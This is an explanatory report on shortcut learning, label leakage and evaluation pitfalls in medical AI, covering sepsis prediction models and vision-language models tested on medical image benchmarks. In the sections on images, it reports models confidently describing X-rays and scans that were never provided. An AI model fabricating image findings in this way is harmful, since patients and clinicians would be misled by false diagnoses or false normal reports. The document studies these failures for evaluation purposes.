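Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, but the hospital sends them to intensive care, where only 6% die. Among other pneumonia patients, 11% die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly give asthma patients a risk of 6%. If doctors then send home everyone with a risk below 8%, they will send home the asthma patients, and 20% of them will die.

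An internal test can't reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set also went to intensive care, so a model that gives them a low risk will score better than one that doesn't. A test at another hospital can't reveal it either if doctors there treat asthma patients just as aggressively.

On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The project team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have corrected what the network had learned about asthma, but they had no way to know what similar patterns it had learned about other groups, such as pregnant women. In the logistic regression, they could see the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

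Caruana and colleagues built a model that uses separate graphs to show how most inputs affect its predictions, which makes it about as easy to correct as logistic regression. It also had a slightly higher AUROC on their dataset (0.857 against 0.843). Its graphs linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

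Readable models can be corrected, but somebody still has to recognise which patterns are wrong. Any doctor would question the asthma rule but could miss a less surprising one. Deleting the asthma input may not fully remove the pattern, because wheezing was also among the 46 inputs and could reproduce part of it.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the decision the model is used for. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

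### Information from after the prediction

The moment of prediction is when a model must produce its output in real use, such as at a patient's arrival or at the end of the first day in hospital. A fair test gives the model only what the record contained at that moment.

Label leakage occurs when a model's input includes information that exists only because the outcome has occurred or because someone suspects it. For example, an antibiotic prescription can leak the label in a model that predicts serious infection. The prescription may come before the official diagnosis, so checking dates won't always catch the problem.

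Diagnosis codes are especially prone to leakage. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code shows when a doctor made the diagnosis, not when the disease began. American hospitals also finalise the billing codes for a stay after the patient has left or died. A researcher who downloads the record later will see those codes attached to the stay, although nobody had them on the first day.

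In the extreme case, a billing code records the outcome the model is meant to predict. Medicare's billing groups for heart attack have separate numbers for patients who left hospital alive (280 to 282) and patients who died there (283 to 285). A model given the group number could predict death in hospital perfectly but would be useless at the bedside. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used these groups only to select heart-attack patients for a separate analysis, and they note that identifying such patients in advance would be a challenge.

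Codes from earlier hospital stays are legitimate inputs because a doctor could have read them when the patient arrived. Codes from the current stay are safe only if the developer can show when staff entered them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so hospitals want a program that warns staff before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, a major supplier of health-record software, built one into its product, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the program.

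According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers of the first version of Epic's sepsis model identified sepsis from billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input.

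Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one American health agencies use, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert might have sped up their treatment. A later meta-analysis, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between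 hospitals.

### Scoring the model before doctors act

An AUROC of 0.63 may still include predictions made after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (high lactate can be a sign that organs lack oxygen). They calculated the AUROC using only scores from before various points in the stay.

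| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Also before any blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Also before any order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The first figure includes scores from after patients had developed sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction. The last figure is no better than guessing. Before any of the four orders, the model flagged 20% of the sepsis cases, and only 5% of its flags were correct, about what random selection would achieve, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

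Doctors don't wait for a patient to meet formal criteria, so in 85% of sepsis cases staff had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met them. The model could therefore gain accuracy by detecting that a doctor was already concerned, without giving the doctor new information.

Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less information earlier in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 when staff first acted, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, patient characteristics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Having less data could therefore explain roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall, and its use of orders could explain the remaining 0.06 or so.

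The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. The researchers represented each stay by its highest score, and a longer stay gives a score more chances to rise. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. This may be why the AUROC dropped below 0.5. The result is also from one hospital, but it is still strong evidence that the model gave doctors there little or no early warning.

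Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of benefits to patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such benefits are possible, since an alert may speed up treatment even when one doctor already suspects sepsis. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

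### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first version.

Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 test, also led the largest evaluation of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). His team followed 227,091 hospital and emergency-department visits at four health systems and again tested scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

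| Scores counted | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Also before any of the three orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, so the new version does not depend much on these orders. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system.

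The new version was better than the first at every site in the head-to-head comparison, but comparing its results with the 2024 study exaggerates the improvement. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in this evaluation, higher than at Michigan in the earlier studies. One likely reason is that this evaluation included many emergency patients who went home within hours and are easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

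The new version could still be using signs of a doctor's concern. Its inputs include diagnoses, drugs given and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Staff may also order a chest X-ray or a routine blood count because they suspect infection, but the evaluation did not count either as a sign that they had recognised sepsis.

The label depends on doctors as well. In this evaluation, a patient could count as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose infection nobody had noticed, the flag would count as a false alarm. The study therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss.

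Doctors would start treating sepsis even before its formal onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

False alarms also remain a problem. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, and scored it in two ways:

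- Taking one score per stay, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay.
- Checking every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an average AUROC of 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience. It may be unusually low, because Wong, Currey and colleagues obtained 0.75 to 0.86 when they retrained models locally and scored individual predictions over a four-hour horizon.

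### How much doctors' actions alone can predict

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform when given almost no information except what staff had done. Using data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, they trained neural networks on first-day charges, which are billing entries for each test, drug and service. A heart-attack patient's list might include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests (which detect heart damage), aspirin and heparin. The networks were not given test results, pulse or blood pressure.

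| Outcome | Charges from day one | Published model using full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The AUROCs in the second column came from different patients at two hospitals, so the gap between the columns is only approximate. The charges model was also at a disadvantage, since it might have only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. But it used each patient's age, sex, insurance and type of admission, which predict a good deal by themselves, so the 0.89 is not due to doctors' actions alone.

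The researchers propose these scores as a benchmark that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. That is a sensible minimum, but a model could beat it by using a little information from test results while still relying mostly on orders. A developer also needs to test the model's predictions from before clinicians place the orders, as Kamran and colleagues did.

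A model that relies on doctors' actions is good enough for some purposes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend such models for staffing and planning. A hospital manager who wants to know how many beds and nurses the wards will need next week can use a forecast based on either blood test results or doctors' decisions to order the tests. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers who have only insurance claims could treat a quickly repeated test as a sign that the first result was abnormal.

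A model that relies on signals of a doctor's suspicion, such as test orders, cannot warn the doctor about a problem the doctor has not yet noticed. These signals can also mislead after the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor rules out the condition, but a model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high-risk. If the doctor then orders more tests because of the rating, those orders could raise it further.

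A model that relies on which tests doctors order may also fail at a new hospital where patients are just as ill but doctors order tests differently. If one hospital measures lactate in everyone with a fever and another only in patients who look very unwell, a lactate order suggests severe illness only at the second hospital.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A prediction is self-fulfilling when acting on it helps bring about the predicted outcome. The title of a 2023 paper by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, indicates that an accurate model can do harm in this way.

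Suppose a hospital gives 200 patients an aggressive treatment. A model sorts them into 100 low-risk patients, of whom 30 die, and 100 high-risk patients, of whom 60 die. Its AUROC is 0.65. Doctors start using the model and stop offering the treatment to high-risk patients, believing it is futile for them. Among the next 200 patients, 30 of the 100 low-risk patients die as before, but 90 of the 100 high-risk patients die. The model has not changed, but its AUROC rises to 0.81 because 30 more high-risk patients died.

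Someone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved. If the hospital retrained it on the new patients, the model would learn that the high-risk group has a 90% chance of dying and give doctors even more reason to withhold treatment. The opposite happened with the asthma patients, whose extra care made a dangerous condition look safe.

Sepsis alerts can create a similar loop by affecting which patients are labeled as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the criteria for that label. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Any effect was probably small, because they found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived and the sites had already used alerts from the old version.

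Effective alerts can instead make a model look worse. If a doctor responds to an alert early enough to prevent sepsis, the patient never meets the criteria and the alert counts as a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues avoided both problems because staff never saw the model's scores. This kind of silent test can't show whether the alerts would help patients, though, because nobody acts on them.

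## Do models that answer questions about medical images look at the image?

A sepsis model can gain accuracy from a doctor's orders, because they reflect what the doctor suspects. The wording of a question about an X-ray can also reveal the answer, so a model may answer correctly without using the X-ray.

Vision-language models accept images and text together. One network turns the image into lists of numbers, another step converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then writes an answer based on the image and the question. The language model has usually learned from huge amounts of text before training on images, so it starts with a lot of medical knowledge that doesn't depend on images.

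Developers test these models on question sets called benchmarks. Each item has one or more images, a question and usually two to five possible answers, one of them correct. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Many questions come from exam materials, picture quizzes in medical journals or radiologists' reports.

### Describing images that do not exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions that referred to an image, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray, but attached no image. The questions covered 20 categories, including medicine, science and art. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. When they added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced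 mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist. Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without providing any of the images. It named diseases far more often than it called the image normal, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. If a patient's image fails to upload, either a false normal report or a false diagnosis could do harm.

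Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces used for the main tests. But adding a line that gave the number of attachments was enough to make them answer as if they could see the images again. Small changes in wording can also matter. In *Hearsay* (2026), Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt used the term "skin mole" but refused every time when the term was "skin lesion".

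### How much of the score remains without images

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six widely used question sets, three of them medical, without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer without images.

This percentage is hard to interpret because guessing also earns points. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing. The researchers' counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical set with five options per question, allow a comparison that accounts for guessing. GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 65.5% with them. Since guessing gives 20%, it kept about half of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 77.8% with them, so it kept about a third.

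The Gemini figures also contradict the paper's statement that every model scored more points without images than it gained from adding them, though they may come from a separate run. Either way, a large share of these scores does not depend on the images, and that share varies between models.

The researchers also took a small language model that had 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and could not process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. It beat all the leading vision-language models on held-out ReXVQA questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

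The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill in reading X-rays. But it is a problem for the benchmark, because the held-out questions came from the same process as the training questions. Any regularities in how people or programs wrote the questions were in both sets, just as a random split leaves images from the same scanner in the training and test sets.

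### Where the answers come from

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such clues in six medical question sets. They gave 13 configurations of freely available models different parts of each question and averaged the results:

| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
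| Options only | 29.7% |

Some of the clues were in the answer options. The correct answer is sometimes longer or more specific than the wrong ones, perhaps because question writers try to make it precise. Wrong answers sometimes contain words such as "always" or "never", which make them easy to reject. A program trained to guess from the options and the name of the question set scored 57.8% on one set where random guessing would score 20%.

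To check whether vision-language models use these clues, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options without changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when the correct answer no longer stood out by its length, and by 3.5 points when the wrong answers no longer contained conspicuous wording. The models also chose the rewritten wrong options more often, which is consistent with their having relied on the clue. Part of the fall may have occurred because rewriting a wrong answer can also make it more plausible.

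Models can use disease frequencies too, as a doctor would, because the age and symptoms given in a question often make one diagnosis much more likely than the others. Models may also have seen some of the questions during training, because many benchmarks are public. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

Developers often identify questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three question sets than when they left out the image without saying so. They suggest that the model answers more cautiously when told to guess, and makes more use of hidden patterns when it answers as if an image were there. They did not test this explanation inside the model, but the result means the usual check can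 miss questions a model can answer without the image.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Mirage Probes* that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that is not there. If so, removing clues from the questions would address only text-based guessing. The researchers found signals in the activity of two open models that helped predict which answers resembled mirages, even when the models had received an image. But they labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave much the same answer without the image, which can also happen when a model reads the image correctly.

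### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning method, B-Clean, that gives every model in a comparison the questions without the images and removes any question that at least one model answers correctly. With three models, this left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of the 1,042 in MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 41.1%, down from 65.5% on the full set, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 52.3%, down from 77.8%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three cleaned sets.

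The method also removes questions that a model answered by luck. Three models guessing at random among five options would together remove 49% of the questions. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so those questions are likely to be harder than average or misleadingly worded. The lower scores therefore don't measure how much the models had relied on text, and the researchers recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

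Strict filtering can also leave a set with a high share of bad questions. On Wang and colleagues' cleaned set of 1,000 questions, their models scored 5.2% without images, less than guessing would give, and 26.6% with all the inputs. The researchers examined 70 of the wrong answers and attributed 29 to faults in the question or its data.

Tests that remove the images show that a high benchmark score is not evidence that a model can read medical images. They don't show what the model does when it receives an image, and Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

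### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A more direct test is to keep the question the same and change the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight freely available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a chest X-ray from Boston showed a particular finding. For each question a system had answered correctly, they substituted an X-ray from another patient. In one version, the new patient had the same status for the finding, so the correct answer did not change. In the other, the new patient had the opposite status, so the system's answer should have changed.

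The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on questions that need the image. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Correct answers kept, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
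| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 100% | 0% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question regardless of the X-ray. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed. The first four systems did use the image. After the finding reversed, they still repeated about half of the answers that had been correct. These systems often misread X-rays, which can also leave an answer unchanged, so they didn't necessarily ignore the image half of the time.

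The text-only model scored 55.3% on the full question set, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On a group of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered yes. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

The researchers also blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image, while a black box of the same size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. The models therefore made some use of the marked area. With the area hidden, one radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers and the other changed 13%, so a doctor can often recognise a finding from the rest of the image too.

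These tests can't rule out the shortcuts described in earlier sections. The swapped X-rays differed in more than the finding, so a model that recognised a chest drain or a bedside X-ray could also have changed its answer in the right direction.

### Similar images, blurred images and black images

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced each image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer in the data. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions but by 48 to 61 on general ones. The method probably exaggerates this difference. The replacement image's answer was recorded for the question paired with that image, so the original answer could still be right. Some of the training pairs, which the researchers collected in the same way, contained practically identical images.

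Their simpler tests are easier to interpret. A general model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.5% on four medical question sets with the real images, 43.5% with blank images and 34.5% with no images. A version that other developers had trained further on medical images and questions scored 58.8% with images and 54.8% without. The further training seems mostly to have improved the model's ability to answer from the text.

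Images can also lose information gradually, for example through poor equipment or file compression. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, added noise or blur in steps to images that MedGemma, Google's medical model, had classified correctly and with confidence. They let the model say that it could not answer. When its rate of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of a fixed guess, it still gave a diagnosis for 16% to 100% of the images, depending on the question set and the kind of damage.

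The researchers ended each series with a completely black image. MedGemma labelled all 346 blacked-out skin images as actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion that was the first option listed. It declined to answer for all 256 blacked-out retinal photographs, but stopped declining altogether when the researchers moved the "cannot answer" option elsewhere in the list. Testing only one order of options can therefore make a model look much more cautious than it is.

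Training can make models better at declining to answer, but it has not solved the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that eliminated mirages on blank images. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model received a real scan of the right kind from the wrong case, so a hospital that mixed up two patients' chest X-rays would still be at risk. The model also declined some questions whose images were valid.

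### Do newer models look more carefully?

The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested it and eight other models on 286 questions with images from Poland's specialist examinations for doctors and dentists. It scored up to 79.0%. It was the only model to outscore the candidates, with 77.8% against their 70.1% on the questions for which the researchers had candidates' answers.

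Across the models, the question text was more useful than the image, and accuracy was lower on the 140 questions that depended mainly on the image. Models also scored above chance when given only the answer options. The researchers found little sign that models had memorised the questions, but the only GPT model they checked was the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Many of the test's images are heart tracings, charts, tables or diagrams rather than scans. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is therefore good evidence of medical knowledge but weaker evidence of skill with X-rays.

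### Familiar shortcuts in a model trained on images and reports

A model that uses the image may still rely on the wrong part of it. MedCLIP learned by matching medical images with text, which could direct it towards signs of disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* tested whether it did by attaching 17 probes to successive layers of its image network and training them to detect disease, without changing MedCLIP itself.

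For collapsed lungs in the NIH archive, the final probe's AUROC was 0.840 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than CheXNet's. For enlarged hearts in Spanish X-rays, the AUROC was 0.917 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.893 on another's. Neither difference is strong evidence of a shortcut.

The researchers also tracked how confident the probes became from layer to layer. In earlier experiments with artificial marks, a small local mark raised confidence in the late layers, whereas noise across the whole image raised it early. With collapsed lungs, confidence rose late, which the researchers read as a sign that the model used drains. But it rose for patients with and without drains, and a pocket of air is also a local feature, so the curves can't show whether the model used the drain or the air.

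The drain labels were also unreliable. For X-rays without a collapsed lung, another program produced them, and three of five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Such errors could hide part of a real gap. It is also unclear whether any reliance on drains came from MedCLIP or from the probes, which were trained on an archive where drains and collapsed lungs often occur together.

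## How can one find out whether a model relies on a shortcut?

Unreliable drain labels made it hard to tell whether MedCLIP used chest drains as a shortcut. Most tests for shortcuts depend on labels for the suspected shortcut, so an audit should start with the data, before anyone trains a model.

Wang and colleagues, who looked for clues in medical question sets, rank the evidence from an audit in four steps. The evidence is weakest when a rule or a reviewer flags a suspicious cue. It is somewhat stronger when a model still finds the right answer from part of the input, such as the question without the image. It is stronger again if the model's behaviour changes once researchers remove the cue, and strongest if an expert also confirms that the edit didn't change the medical content. The same ranking works for X-rays and health records.

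### Auditing the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It measures the two conditions for a shortcut, the feature's association with the label and a model's ability to detect the feature. It needs the images or records, the labels, and a list of recorded attributes such as age, hospital and scanner.

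Utility measures how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is the mutual information between them:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, half of the patients are ill, and scanner A took 80% of the ill patients' X-rays and 20% of the healthy patients'. Without the scanner, the two labels are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the scanner is known, one label has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, so H(Y|A) is 0.72 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.28 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and rescales the result so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

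Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true values. The prediction for each case comes from a network that was not trained on that case.

A network might predict an attribute only by recognising the disease. If melanoma patients tend to be older, a network could guess age from the melanoma even if nothing else in the image revealed age. G-AUDIT therefore conditions on the label, meaning that it trains separate networks on malignant and benign images.

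Conditioning on the label is a mistake when the input affects the label rather than the reverse, as when a patient's state on the first day of intensive care affects whether they die. Suppose trauma and infection are unrelated, but either can kill. Among patients who died, those without trauma are more likely to have had an infection, so the two seem related. Death is a collider here, meaning that it has two causes, and comparing only patients with the same outcome creates a link between those causes. For such tasks, G-AUDIT does not split the data by label.

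Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

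The year and the image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had shrunk every image to the same size before training, so the networks must have inferred the original size from some other trace. The networks could detect skin colour fairly well, but it was unrelated to malignancy in these data, so a classifier would gain nothing by using it.

In a balanced dataset, a yes-or-no mark that agreed with the label in 63% of images would have a utility of about 0.05. To see how much damage such a weak link could do, the researchers planted an artificial mark that a network could always detect, and varied how closely it followed the label. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark had the same utility as the year and image size, the AUROC dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real attributes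 are harder to detect and their link to the label is unlikely to be completely reversed in a hospital.

They also audited 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the data as a negative number, so any model could detect that nobody had recorded one. The use of ventilators and of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. These treatments reflect how ill the patient is as well as what staff did, so the audit can't determine whether a model should use them.

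Someone with clinical knowledge has to make that decision, because a real sign of disease would also score high on both measures. An audit of the data also can't show what a particular model learned. Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have detected the chest-drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only if somebody had recorded the drains, and the NIH archive came without drain labels.

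### Probing the model

An auditor with access to a trained model's internal features can probe them for a recorded attribute. Glocker and colleagues showed that a high probe score does not mean that the model's diagnosis depends on the attribute.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares two networks trained to detect fluid around the lung, each on 10,000 Stanford X-rays. In the first network's training set, almost every X-ray with fluid came from a woman and almost every X-ray without it came from a man. The second network's set had equal numbers of each. On a balanced test set, the first network's accuracy for its worst group was much lower than the second's, which suggests that the first had used sex as a shortcut. But a probe predicted sex about equally well from both networks (0.924 and 0.909). With another network design, the gap was wider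 (0.877 against 0.758). A probe score therefore sometimes reflects reliance on a shortcut, but an auditor can't tell when.

A low probe score is more informative than a high one, because a model cannot use information that its features do not contain. But a flexible network may find information that a simple probe misses.

One way to look for shortcuts is to run many detection methods and see whether they agree. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20, and its developers tested 12 of them on artificial features with and without planted shortcuts. Three of the methods raised an alarm every time there was no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms but would miss a weak shortcut, which only five methods flagged, presumably including the three that always raise an alarm. Agreement also doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut that is present, because many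 of the methods only check whether features differ between groups.

### Comparing groups and matching patients

Tests that use only a model's outputs also work on commercial products, whose internal features a hospital can't see. The simplest is to measure the model's performance separately for patients with and without the suspect feature, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with drains. This requires every test case to be labelled for the feature. Performance may also differ because one group has harder cases, and small groups will differ by chance.

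An audit that only correlates a model's outputs with image features can wrongly suggest that a sound model relies on a shortcut. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a model that uses cloudy areas in the lung rather than a shortcut. Such an audit could still find a link between the model's outputs and the shortcut, because the shortcut and the cloudy areas tend to appear together.

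Matching the test set removes the link between the suspect feature and the disease. With the 1,000 X-rays above, an auditor would draw 100 ill and 100 healthy patients from each scanner. A model that recognised only the scanner would fall from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.50, while a model that relied only on signs of disease should score about the same. In this kind of test, the New York hip-fracture model fell to chance and the Adelaide model kept its score.

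The matched set contains only 400 of the 1,000 X-rays, so its results are less precise, and each extra variable leaves fewer patients who can be matched. Matching can also be too strict if it removes a real sign of the disease, such as fever in pneumonia. A stable score rules out reliance only on the variables used for matching. A more severe test reverses the link between shortcut and disease. Rudolph and colleagues did this by comparing undrained collapsed lungs with healthy lungs that had a tube beside them.

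It also helps to know how well recorded attributes predict the diagnosis without the image. *Mask of Truth* trained simple classifiers on only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection in a Spanish archive. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. An image model's AUROC of 0.78 for an enlarged heart in the same archive would therefore be very weak evidence that it recognises the condition.

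### Hiding the disease, or everything else

Auditors can also hide the part of the image where the disease should be. They need to know where a doctor would look, but not what the shortcut is. *Mask of Truth* trained networks on several versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the same archive. Some versions hid the lungs and others showed only the lungs. Half of these versions used a rectangle instead of the lungs' exact outline, because the outline itself can carry information.

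Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs blacked out still had AUROCs of at least 0.74 for all five findings. A radiology resident looking at images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible when only the area inside the lungs' exact outline was blacked out.

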